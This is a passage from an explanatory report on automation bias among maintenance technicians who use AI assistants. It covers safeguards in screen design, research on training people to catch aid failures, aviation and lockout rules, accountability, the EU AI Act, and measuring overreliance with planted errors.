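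In the pump-seal example, the assistant answered a question about a "P-200" with the P-200A procedure, which has no step for releasing the pressure trapped in the technician's P-200B. The screen described here combines the choices above that seem most likely to help, but nobody has tested it.

When the technician types "P-200", the assistant asks whether the pump is a P-200A or a P-200B before showing any steps. It includes a picture of where the plate is and selects neither option in advance. He can also photograph the plate. The assistant then searches only the manual for that variant. If the work order contains an equipment number, the software compares it with the plate and stops if the two differ.

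The procedure appears with the pump's model code and the manual's revision in large type at the top. Software checks the revision against the manufacturer's current list and shows a warning if it is out of date. Each step has the manual line it came from printed below it.

Before the step for loosening the seal plate, the technician must enter the casing gauge reading on the screen, open the bleed valve, wait, and enter the reading again. The next step appears only when the second reading is zero. The first reading tests the gauge. If the gauge shows 3 bar before the bleed and zero after, it is evidently working. If it shows zero both times, either the casing was never under pressure or the gauge is stuck, and the screen displays an instruction to find out which before going on.

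Someone at the plant has to write the pressure step as a fixed rule for any job that opens a pump casing, and ordinary software has to insert it regardless of the model's output. If the step came from the language model or the retrieved page, it would be lost, along with everything else specific to the P-200B, whenever the search returned the P-200A page.

| Element | Errors it catches | Errors it leaves | Cost to the technician |
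|---|---|---|---|
| Variant confirmed from the plate | A question without the B; a search that ranks the wrong manual first | A wrong or swapped plate; a choice made from memory | A walk to the plate, or a photo |
| Revision checked against the current list | An outdated procedure | A current procedure that is itself wrong | None, unless the list is out of date |
| Manual's line under each step | An invented value, an altered step, two procedures blended | Anything wrong in the manual; differences he looks at and doesn't notice | More scrolling |
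| Warnings copied word for word | A caution lost in the summary | A warning he scrolls past | More scrolling |
| Gauge reading before and after the bleed | Trapped pressure, even after a wrong-variant answer; many stuck gauges | A number typed without looking; a blocked line to the gauge | A minute or two at the pump |
| No steps without a matching page | Steps guessed from general knowledge | A page that matches and is wrong | A trip to the manual |

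The first element, confirming the variant, corrects the whole procedure, including the steps unrelated to pressure. The fifth, the gauge reading, protects him from being sprayed even if the answer is still wrong. Someone who picks P-200A from memory gets the wrong manual and a procedure that matches it line by line, and then reads 3 bar on a pump that should have vented itself.

The gauge step can become less effective with repetition. A P-200A always reads zero, so technicians in a plant with 40 P-200As and two P-200Bs will soon learn the answer and may type it without looking, much as the detergent-factory operators turned over their cards without doing the task. The software could ask only on the P-200B, where the reading varies, but then the protection would depend on having the right variant, which is what went wrong here. Because hot liquid is involved, asking on every pump is safer.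 Requiring a photo of the gauge instead of a typed number would make the check harder to skip, but would add a few seconds per job.

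## Training that changes checking behaviour

Requiring a gauge reading helps only if the technician looks at the gauge, and many employers will try to ensure that with training. Extra practice and orders to check do little, and a short briefing may help somewhat. Letting people experience real failures of the aid works better, but it may protect them only against the kinds of failure they have experienced.

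### Practice, orders and briefings

Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Extra manual training on a flight simulation didn't help either. This isn't surprising, because the people in the gauge experiments already knew how to spot a malfunction.

Skitka tested three kinds of instruction in the experiment that compared students working alone with pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map, and another that they must check every direction. She told a third group that they must check every direction and also explained omission errors, commission errors and how to prevent them. The aid then gave each person or pair six wrong directions.

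| What the students were told | Wrong directions followed (of 6) | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 | 43% |

The explanation seems to have helped, although students who heard it still followed more than two in six wrong directions. It made no difference to omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), which appears to be the published version of this experiment, reports the same pattern.

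The evidence that the explanation helped is weaker than Skitka's reported test value (*F*) of 12.80 suggests. The averages and standard deviations in her report imply a value of about 3.8 if the groups were equal in size. On those figures, the group given the explanation clearly did better than the group told that they could check, but its lead over the group ordered to check could easily be chance.

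A briefing may work better against commission errors because a wrong direction appears on the screen, where it can remind people of what they heard, while an event that the aid fails to announce gives no such reminder. If that is the reason, briefings suit maintenance assistants fairly well, since their wrong answers always appear on the screen. But the students in Skitka's study started work almost immediately after the briefing, and a technician may not see a wrong answer until two months after his.

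Adding a second person didn't help the students. Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study in which crews of professional pilots also made these errors, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. A plant that sends two technicians to a job therefore can't assume that one of them is checking the assistant.

### Meeting the aid's failures

The Berlin researchers who developed the AutoCAMS plant simulation ran two studies on exposing trainees to an aid's failures. In one, some trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the plant more often when no alarm was on.

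In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. The students had a four-hour session on finding faults by hand, then returned on another day to learn to use a diagnostic aid. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check.

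For half the students, the aid then failed to report two of ten training faults. They had to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. The other half trained with an aid that reported all ten. Every diagnosis either group saw in training was correct.

The test lasted 100 minutes and had 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for faults 10 and 13, and it gave a wrong diagnosis for fault 14.

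| | Had met missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |

The 18% is 2 of 11 students, and the 80% is apparently 8 of 10. Even with so few people, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

The students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others on the second missed alarm, presumably because they had learned from the first what they hadn't learned from the warning. Technicians may likewise learn to check without this training after their first bad failure, but that failure will cost their employer less on a training rig than on a customer's gearbox. They also have to find out about the failure, and often they don't.

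When the wrong diagnosis came, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Experiencing missed alarms also hadn't made students check the earlier diagnoses more carefully. On average, both groups had opened about 60% of the readings needed to confirm them.

The students who caught the wrong diagnosis on the last fault had checked the aid more thoroughly on the first nine, when it was right. Their average verification score on those nine faults was 0.89, compared with 0.49 for the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of those who accepted it had nonetheless opened every reading they needed on the last fault. A supervisor could still learn something about who is at risk by watching how people check correct answers, before the aid gives a wrong one. But Bahner and colleagues didn't assign anyone to check more, so the students with high scores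 may simply have understood the plant better.

With only 11 or 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The case for a specific effect is stronger because the two studies found opposite patterns. Missed alarms made people watch the plant more closely but didn't improve their checking of diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses better but didn't make them watch the plant more closely. In another experiment, people who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow its wrong diagnoses when tested a week later.

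Bahner and colleagues see something good in this, because it shows that people can trust one function of an aid and distrust another. Lee and See recommend this functional specificity. The students' trust also matched their experience, since every diagnosis in training had been right. But when training shows people where an aid fails, it also unintentionally gives them the impression that the aid is reliable elsewhere. A course that demonstrates only invented torque values could leave technicians more confident that the assistant always finds the right manual.

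Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover failures of every function the automation performs. For a maintenance assistant, it is hard to say what counts as a separate function. Instructions for the wrong machine variant and an invented torque value both reach the technician as written steps, so seeing one error may make him more careful about the other. But he has to check the variant against the machine's plate and the torque value against the manual's table, and he may learn only the check he has practised.

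### How long the lesson lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how one early failure changes what people do at the next. In this study, the second AutoCAMS experiment described earlier, students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were much less likely to accept another. The students fall into four groups of 22, according to how many correct diagnoses came just before the final wrong one.

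| Accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen one early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The benefit looks smaller after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but only 11 people in the whole experiment accepted the wrong diagnosis, too few to establish that the lesson wears off. The data on students' checking are better evidence. Students who had seen an early failure showed no sign of checking less over four half-hour blocks.

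That is about two hours, but an employer wants to know whether the training still works months later. The experiment that tested people after a one-week delay is only slightly encouraging, because the differences in trust produced by the training disappeared during the three-hour test. Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust and checking don't always match, so this doesn't prove that the checking habits disappeared too.

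Too much exposure to failures could make technicians reject good answers. Reichenbach and colleagues found that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the trust lost after a single early failure, which would be about a working week for a technician who asks four questions a day.

The students' behavior is more reassuring, because those who had seen a failure took no detectably longer to accept or reject a diagnosis, even though they checked more. Technicians may lose more time, though, since a check that takes a mouse click in AutoCAMS may require them to remove a cover. The researchers also didn't measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, which would reveal under-reliance. Any course that exposes trainees to failures should measure this.

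An early failure may also make later ones less damaging to trust. When the aid failed a second time, the students' trust fell less than it had after the first failure. Similarly, a technician who has seen the assistant make mistakes in training may be less likely to delete the app when it makes one at work. But the students' trust was already lower before the second failure, and that alone may explain the smaller drop.

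### Physicians with faulty advice from ChatGPT

There is little evidence on training people to catch a language model's errors. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which physicians with AI-literacy training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the physicians got suggestions without errors, while the rest got suggestions with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

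Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the faulty ones. The newsletter reports this as a drop of 14 percentage points, but the averages differ by 11.6. A wrong suggestion probably lowered accuracy by more than either figure, because only three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, accuracy on the cases with errors was about 23 points lower in the group given faulty suggestions.

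AI-Rx concludes that this "isn't an education problem". The trial doesn't support that, because the physicians in both groups had been trained, and untrained ones might have done much worse. Both groups also had ChatGPT, so part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions helping one group. Physicians without ChatGPT might have scored somewhere in between.

The trial shows that physicians can still miss many wrong answers after AI-literacy training. If the course mostly explained that language models make mistakes, it resembled the warning that all of Bahner's students received, and 74% of them still accepted a wrong diagnosis. A better trial would have one group of physicians spend the same number of hours practising on real wrong suggestions, with feedback after each.

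### Keeping the ability to diagnose

A technician who can no longer diagnose faults can't catch a wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when a person has to take over from automation, something is probably wrong with the process and it needs unusual actions. The person therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to give them less practice.

In their first AutoCAMS experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested for skill loss by having students run the plant by hand before and after a period with an aid. Students whose aid only diagnosed faults, or diagnosed them and listed the repair steps, improved at keeping the plant in range by hand about as much as students who never had an aid. Students whose aid also carried out the repair did not improve in the same way.

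All the groups, however, improved at finding faults, including those whose aid had named every fault for them. These students still checked most diagnoses thoroughly, so they kept practicing diagnosis. Maintenance assistants also name the fault and leave the repair to the technician, but the same improvement may not occur in technicians who accept the answer and order the part, because they don't get that practice.

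The students had also used the aid for only a few hours. Manzey and colleagues warn that these effects normally develop over months and years, so their experiment may understate them. An apprentice, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. If the assistant has always told him when a compressor's valve is leaking, he may not learn how the pressures behave when the valve is sound.

The obvious remedy is for technicians to keep diagnosing some faults without help. Suppose each technician works out one fault a week alone before opening the assistant, and this takes an extra 15 minutes. That adds up to 12 hours over 48 working weeks. No experiment described here shows that one fault a week is enough, but 12 hours a year is a modest amount of time to spend on keeping someone in the plant who can tell when the assistant is wrong. The faults should vary, because a technician who practises only on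 conveyors may lose skill with other equipment.

### An invented half-day course

The course below is an untested example of how to apply these results to a maintenance assistant. Most of it extrapolates from students and simulated plants to technicians and written answers.

| Minutes | What technicians do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hear how the assistant goes wrong and how people come to follow it | Skitka's briefing, which reduced commission errors among students |
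| 70 | Judge 14 answers, seven of them wrong, with feedback after each | Failure exposure in AutoCAMS; its use with written answers is extrapolated |
| 15 | Take a break | |
| 45 | Choose the reading that would prove a diagnosis wrong | Extrapolated from people who looked at readings without taking them in |
| 75 | Handle 15 mixed answers without knowing how many are wrong | Extrapolated |
| 15 | See their own results and the assistant's real error rate | Extrapolated |

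The 14 answers form seven pairs, one for each kind of error described earlier, from an accepted false premise to an invented value. In each pair, one answer is right and the other contains that error. For example, technicians get the same seal procedure for a P-200A, where it is correct, and for a P-200B, where it leaves out the step that releases the pressure. The instructor uses a drained pump with a gauge set to read 3 bar, to avoid spraying anyone.

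Each technician must write down whether they would follow the AI's answer and what they would check first, before the instructor tells them anything. If they would have followed a wrong answer, the instructor shows them at the machine what would have happened and which check would have caught the error. This demonstration takes the place of the AutoCAMS alarm, which stays on after a wrong repair.

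The pairs also discourage technicians from rejecting everything. Half the answers are right, and the instructor corrects technicians who reject a right answer as well as those who follow a wrong one.

#### Choosing the reading

Technicians naturally look for readings that fit the diagnosis, but a reading can fit and still be useless as a check. Suppose an engine overheats and the assistant's diagnosis is that the thermostat, a valve that lets coolant through to the radiator, is stuck shut. The temperature gauge reads high, as the diagnosis predicts, but it would also read high with a broken fan or a clogged radiator.

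On this engine, the hose from the thermostat to the radiator is a better place to check. If the valve is stuck shut, little hot coolant gets through, so the hose should stay fairly cool. The technician can measure its temperature with an infrared thermometer without opening anything.

Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Say the assistant is right about 90% of such faults. With the valve stuck shut, the hose stays cool 95% of the time, and with any other fault it stays cool 20% of the time. If the hose turns out to be hot, the chance that the assistant is right becomes

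(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36%

A hot hose lowers the probability that the diagnosis is right from 90% to 36%, and a cool one raises it to about 98%. The temperature gauge leaves it at 90%, because the gauge reads high whether or not the diagnosis is right.

In the exercise, technicians get nine diagnoses, with five minutes for each. They name one reading, write down what it would be if the diagnosis were wrong, and then check it. Manzey and colleagues found that people can look at information without taking it in, and writing the prediction first is meant to prevent this. Someone who has written "hot means it isn't the thermostat" should find it harder to overlook a hot hose.

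#### The mixed run and the score

Four of the 15 answers in the mixed run are wrong. The technician works with the manual and the machine under normal time pressure, and gets feedback after each answer. At the end he sees what share of the four wrong answers he followed and what share of the 11 right ones he rejected.

Those figures are too rough to use for certifying technicians. Someone who would follow 40% of wrong answers in the long run still has a 13% chance of catching all four (0.6⁴). The results are more useful for showing the instructor which errors the whole group misses.

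The course also makes the assistant seem to fail more often than it does, because 11 of the 29 answers in the two judging exercises are wrong. At a realistic rate, technicians would see too few errors to learn much. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, they would need to judge about 140 answers to see seven errors, which would take almost 12 hours at five minutes per answer. The instructor should end the course by giving the real error rate, broken down by machine if the plant has the data, and say plainly that errors were far more common in the course than they will be at work.

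A plant with enough technicians could test whether training on some kinds of error helps them catch others. It would train half of them on wrong variants, outdated revisions and omitted cautions, and the other half on missed pages, blended procedures and invented values. A month later, it would test everyone on all six in the training room. If each half improves only on the errors it trained on, the plant has to cover every kind of error separately and add an exercise whenever the assistant starts failing in a new way.

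## Workplace rules, accountability and measuring reliance in service

Training can teach a technician which check to make, but he may still skip it when the line is down and six more jobs are waiting. Skipping it can make sense for him, because the check takes up his time and his employer pays for the gearbox if it fails. Employers and regulators can change these incentives by requiring the check and by revising what technicians are held accountable for.

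### Working from approved data

Aviation has the strictest rule on written instructions, which in the United States is 14 CFR 43.13. Under the July 2026 text in eCFR's *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*, anyone maintaining an aircraft must use "the methods, techniques, and practices prescribed in the current manufacturer's maintenance manual", the manufacturer's airworthiness instructions, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The European counterpart, point 145.A.45 of the EU's rules for repair organizations, requires them to hold and use current maintenance data. Those that write their own work cards must copy the data accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual.

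An AI paraphrase does not replace the manual. If an assistant shortens a page to six steps and drops a caution, a mechanic who follows all six has still departed from the required method. He can use the assistant to find the page, as long as he then works from the page itself. webAI's pages-only mode and the search tool tested with licensed aircraft technicians both fit this way of working.

Airlines have more freedom because 43.13(c) generally lets them follow their own maintenance manuals, and FAA's *AC 120-77A* describes how they may depart from the manufacturer's information. An airline could therefore let an AI draft a procedure, have its engineers review it, and put it in the manual. Every mechanic would then get the same text with a revision date. An answer the AI gives directly to a mechanic has had no such review, and he might get a different one if he asked again.

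The meaning of "current" in this rule can be unclear. In 2010 an inspector at a repair company, Constant Aviation, wrote to the FAA's lawyers to ask about it. A language model can't work out from the dates on the pages which revision applies to which aircraft, so someone at the company using the assistant has to decide this and enter it in the software.

*FAA Shall Means Shall Unless It Doesn't* (2017), an article by the law firm Fox Rothschild, warns that ignoring required methods can violate several regulations and may even bring criminal liability. That liability can extend well beyond the mechanic who approves the work. A mechanic who could lose his license has a much stronger reason to spend six minutes checking the manual than the technician in the earlier example, who faced only an awkward conversation and some rework after the gearbox was ruined.

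The rule's obvious weakness is that a mechanic can sign for work "in accordance with" a page he never opened. It also depends on a good manual. The detergent factory whose standard instructions dated from 2003 or 2004 would have to update them before ordering anyone to follow them. A plant with decent manuals could apply the aviation rule to a short list of dangerous or expensive jobs and let technicians work from the AI's summary on everything else.

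### Independent inspection and energy isolation

US airlines must also identify work that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and must not let the person who did that work inspect it (14 CFR 121.369 and 121.371). European repair organizations must have a way to catch errors after any critical maintenance task.

An inspector adds little if he relies on the same AI answer as the mechanic. Suppose a mechanic follows 40% of the AI's wrong steps, and an inspector with his own copy of the manual misses 30% of the resulting errors. Then 12% of the wrong steps get past both. If the inspector instead compares the work with the mechanic's AI-written steps, the two will match and all 40% will get through. He should therefore start from the machine's plate and find the manual page himself. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but unlike an inspector,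 those students didn't have a defined job or sign for it.

Inspection also comes too late to catch some errors. An inspector can re-measure a bolt's torque but can't tell from a finished pump seal whether the mechanic released the pressure before opening the casing.

Under the US workplace rule on energy isolation, often called lockout (29 CFR 1910.147), workers must cut a machine off from its energy sources, lock it in that state, release any stored energy, and verify that the isolation worked before they begin. On the invented P-200B pump, that means opening the bleed valve and reading the casing gauge, whatever steps the assistant gave.

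The assistant's wrong procedure for that pump began with locking out the motor and closing both valves. A technician could easily mistake this for complete isolation, but the danger was the liquid trapped between the valves. Isolation steps should therefore come from a fixed sheet for each machine, not from a language model. The US rule already requires written procedures for most machines. It also requires employers to have each procedure inspected at least once a year by someone who doesn't use it, which is a good time to check whether people actually read the gauge.

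### Being answerable for accuracy or for speed

Rules like these work only if people follow them when unsupervised. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether holding people accountable for their performance changed how they used an automated aid. Their 181 participants did a simulated flight task with an aid that missed some events and gave some wrong directions. Those held accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors. Holding people accountable for speed had no such benefit.

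Goal-setting may explain this result better than accountability does. Telling people they will have to answer for their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal, and people tend to put their effort into whatever goal they are given. The speed result fits this explanation well, because participants who had to answer for their speed should also have checked more if accountability made people more careful in general. The result for overall performance fits a little less well, because that goal is less specific, though nobody could do well overall without being accurate.

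An employer could separate the two explanations by giving one group of crews an accuracy goal and another the same goal plus a weekly talk in which they justify their decisions. If the groups do equally well, the talks are unnecessary.

Other studies give mixed support. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, unless they were held accountable. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that trying to make professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who were told that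 the system could make errors checked its recommendations more than those who got only general information, but those who were told that the decision was their responsibility did not.

A distinction in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) may explain some of this. Responsibility is an obligation, while accountability means being prepared to explain to somebody what you did. A sentence on the login screen that makes the technician "responsible for verifying all answers" gives him an obligation but no reason to expect anyone to ask about the pump he fixed on Tuesday.

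Wilkins also notes that earlier experiments had a researcher present as an authority figure, while a technician in a customer's yard has none. He had 40 people play a computer simulation after telling half of them to expect an interview and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The groups differed on three of 11 measures, and all three concerned how they played. That suggests accountability can work without a supervisor present, but the second group may have tried less because they thought nobody was recording the game. We also don't know how long the effect lasts. If it fades in a week, an annual review won't make technicians check AI answers more during the rest of the year.

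### Job-time targets

Workshops often hold technicians accountable for speed. If a technician is expected to finish eight jobs in an eight-hour shift, he has 60 minutes for each. If he spends six more minutes per job looking up the procedure, he finishes about 7.3 jobs and appears 9% slower than a colleague who never checks. The colleague's mistakes may not show up for months, and may then be recorded against someone else.

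According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, time pressure and productivity targets lead people to routinely accept AI output instead of checking it carefully. The article is commentary, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the speed result. CSET treats the organization as one of three influences on automation bias, along with the user and the technical design.

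The easiest change is to allow time for the check. The target becomes 66 minutes for a job that requires a manual lookup, and the software records the lookup separately so that it doesn't count against anyone. Another option is to count a job as finished only if the same fault doesn't recur within 30 days. That makes technicians answerable for accuracy as well as speed, though it would be unfair to blame them for a defective part.

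A supervisor could also pick two jobs a week and ask what the technician checked and what reading would have changed his mind. The supervisor should announce this practice beforehand. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock in which accountability generally worked best when people knew about it before deciding and didn't know what their audience wanted to hear. If technicians know that the supervisor loves or hates the assistant, they will probably give answers that match his opinion.

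### Who should answer for a wrong answer?

Matt Liotta of the charter company FlyExclusive has a rule for staff who copy text from an AI and send it on: "you better be ready to own it because it's yours". In AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026), he also admits that users, including himself, get lazy about checking "because it's always right", until a recipient finds an error.

The rule is reasonable for an executive who chose to use the tool and had time to read the text. It is less fair to a technician whose employer bought the assistant, gave him 60 minutes for the job and took away the printed manual. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) argues that the people who design, make and deploy technology should be accountable for the new risks it creates at work, rather than the workers. In its example, an AI braking system on a forklift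 fails to recognize a person, and the driver has no record that would show why.

Technicians also need a record of what the assistant told them. If it gave a technician the wrong torque value in March and the vendor has since replaced the model, asking again in May may not reproduce the error. The employer should therefore keep the original answer, the retrieved passages and the model version. Managers reviewing a failed repair can easily underestimate how convincing the advice was.

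Putting all the blame for a bad answer on the vendor gives technicians less reason to look at the gauge. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that computer systems can weaken users' sense of responsibility. It seems best to hold technicians responsible for the checks they had the time and information to make, and the employer and vendor responsible for the rest.

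### EU law in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

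Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Most maintenance assistants probably won't count as high-risk on either date. An assistant normally counts through product law only if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Under the amended definition, a safety component is either meant to prevent harm or would endanger people or property if it failed. AI that only assists users in ways unrelated to safety doesn't qualify.

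A vendor will say that its chat assistant is user assistance, but the definition includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and the wrong pump-seal answer sprayed the technician with hot liquid. But the AI must also be a *component* of a product or of an AI system, and an app on a technician's phone isn't obviously a component of the pump. Regulators or courts may have to settle this.

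| Assistant | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| App that finds manual pages or answers questions | Probably not high-risk |
| AI built into a machine that decides when a guard may open | Possibly high-risk, but mainly under machinery law |
| AI that serves as a safety component in running a water or power supply | High-risk from December 2027 |
| AI that uses the assistant's logs to evaluate technicians | Probably high-risk from December 2027 |

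The last row covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behavior, which Annex III lists as high-risk. A plant whose assistant carries no duties under the high-risk rules could therefore take some on by adding an AI feature that scores the assistant's users.

The amendment also moved machinery out of the part of the Act where the high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Ståhl and Romani object that workers' protections are uncertain until then, because technical standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. For aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain rules about AI safety components, and the amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, according to *What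 the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

Every employer in the EU that uses an AI assistant, whatever the assistant's risk class, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, considering what they know and the setting in which they will use the tool. AI providers have the same duty towards their own staff. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes in the rules, describes the duty as softened from one of result to one of effort. That somewhat overstates the change, because the old version required measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy only "to their best extent". The new version makes explicit that nobody has to guarantee any particular level.

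An employer could probably satisfy this duty with an hour of slides on how language models work, but the experiments on training give little reason to think this would reduce overreliance. An employer that wants to reduce equipment damage should spend the hour on real examples of wrong answers from the AI.

Aviation authorities have written about AI mostly in more general terms. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. None of these documents makes a chatbot's summary approved data, so 43.13 and its European counterpart matter more to a mechanic using a tablet.

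### Measuring calibration from ordinary work

An employer can measure how accurate the assistant is and how accurate technicians expect it to be. An expert first grades a random sample of answers for each kind of machine. Grading 100 compressor answers at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, and if 80 are right, the assistant's true accuracy on compressors is probably between 71% and 87%. The employer then asks technicians how many of ten compressor answers they expect to be right. If they say nine or ten, they trust the assistant too much.

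Expectations predict behavior only loosely, so the employer also needs records of what people do.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages opened | Whether technicians check more on gearboxes than on plastic covers | A technician can open a page without reading it, or read the page for the wrong machine |
| Corrections entered when closing a job | Which machines the assistant gets wrong | People correct only the errors they notice |
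| Removed parts that work on a test bench | Wrong diagnoses that someone followed | Some faults appear only when the part is hot or vibrating |
| Repeat visits within 30 days | Repairs that didn't cure the fault | Defective parts also cause them, and technicians may ask the assistant about harder jobs |

Removed parts can show when a mechanic wrongly followed the assistant, but they usually get too little attention. If the assistant diagnoses a bad pump, and the mechanic replaces it and also cleans the filter, the machine will run and he will record a bad pump, even if the dirty filter was the only fault. Testing a sample of the old pumps would show how many were sound. That is fairly direct evidence of commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and it doesn't depend on the mechanic noticing his mistake.

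Supervisors can learn more from comparing machines than from overall averages. Suppose technicians open the cited page for 20% of both conveyor and compressor answers, although the assistant is right 98% of the time on conveyors and 80% on compressors. Their trust has poor resolution because they check both equally despite the difference in accuracy, and the supervisor can tell them to check compressor answers more often.

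### How many planted errors?

None of those records gives the overreliance rate. To calculate it, the employer needs a known set of wrong answers. The number required for a 95% margin of error *m* around a rate *p* is approximately

1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 wrong answers (3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01). A margin of 5 points requires about 384. If the rate is nearer 20%, about 61 are enough for the 10-point margin.

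Planting known errors is much quicker than collecting natural ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, an expert has to grade about 1,920 answers to find 96 natural errors, which takes 320 hours at ten minutes each.

The formula assumes that every planted error is an independent test, which is true only if 96 technicians get one each. Several errors given to the same person reveal less, because some people follow nearly everything and others hardly anything. With *k* errors per person, the required number grows by a factor of

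1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the correlation between one person's responses to different errors. In Rejc's experiment with the mixing rig, the number of wrong instructions followed varied about twice as much between people as expected by chance. Each person faced three errors, so this implies an *r* of about 0.5, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only 18 people. If each technician gets four errors, the factor is 2.5, so the employer needs about 240 planted errors across 60 technicians.

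A workshop with eight mechanics can't reach that number in a reasonable time, but it can still use planted errors for training or pool its results with other sites.

### Planting errors safely

Planted errors are safest in a simulator or on a drained training machine, and for aircraft they should be used nowhere else. Giving a mechanic false instructions for an aircraft that will carry passengers would be very hard to defend, even with a plan to stop him in time. But people in these settings know they are being tested and probably check more than they would at work.

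Airport security avoids this problem with software that projects images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then reveals the test after the screener responds. Nothing dangerous can happen in between, because the weapon doesn't exist. A maintenance employer could do nearly the same by planting a wrong diagnosis and stopping the technician when he tries to order the part. The screen would then show that this was a test and give the correct diagnosis. If he rejects the planted diagnosis, he should learn of the test just as quickly.

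Planting an error to measure a technician's reliance on the AI is suitable only for jobs that can't go ahead without the ordered part, and only where an unnecessary inspection of the machine can't hurt anyone. Nobody should plant an error in a repair step, because the technician may read all the steps at once and start work without looking at the tablet again. The software must also have a connection so that a message to stop can reach the technician.

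Planted errors are a form of failure exposure, so technicians who meet them will probably check more afterward. That is good for the plant, but it makes later measurements look better than the rate at a site without tests. If a technician asks about 900 questions a year and gets four planted errors, they make up less than half a percent of his answers and shouldn't do much harm to his trust in the good ones. The test should also score how technicians respond to correct answers, or the employer may reward people who reject everything.

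### Consent and surveillance

A log that shows whether technicians check the AI's answers can also show how long each of them spends on toilet breaks. Researchers who tested factory operators by asking them for a password warned that such tests can turn into surveillance. The risk is greater with a tool that people use all day.

Before the program starts, employers should tell technicians that it includes planted errors, what the software records and who sees those records, but not when a test will come. In the EU, data protection law applies to these logs whether or not the assistant is classified as high-risk. Consent is usually a weak legal basis for keeping them because employees can't easily refuse their employer, so the employer will generally need another basis. In any case, the employer should agree on the rules with the workforce or its representatives.

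Using the results for discipline would also make them unreliable as measurements. If a technician's bonus depends on which pages he opens, he will open them all without reading them. He will also stop entering corrections if they make him look slow or gullible, and the plant will lose its best information about where the assistant fails.

Each technician could see his own results while supervisors see only the group's. Technicians may then check less, since people in the accountability experiment checked more when they had to answer for their accuracy. The weekly talk about two jobs could supply that pressure without a score, because the supervisor asks about the technician's reasons. In a crew of five, group results do little to hide how each person did, so a small workshop should let its vendor or trade association combine the figures from several sites before a supervisor sees them.
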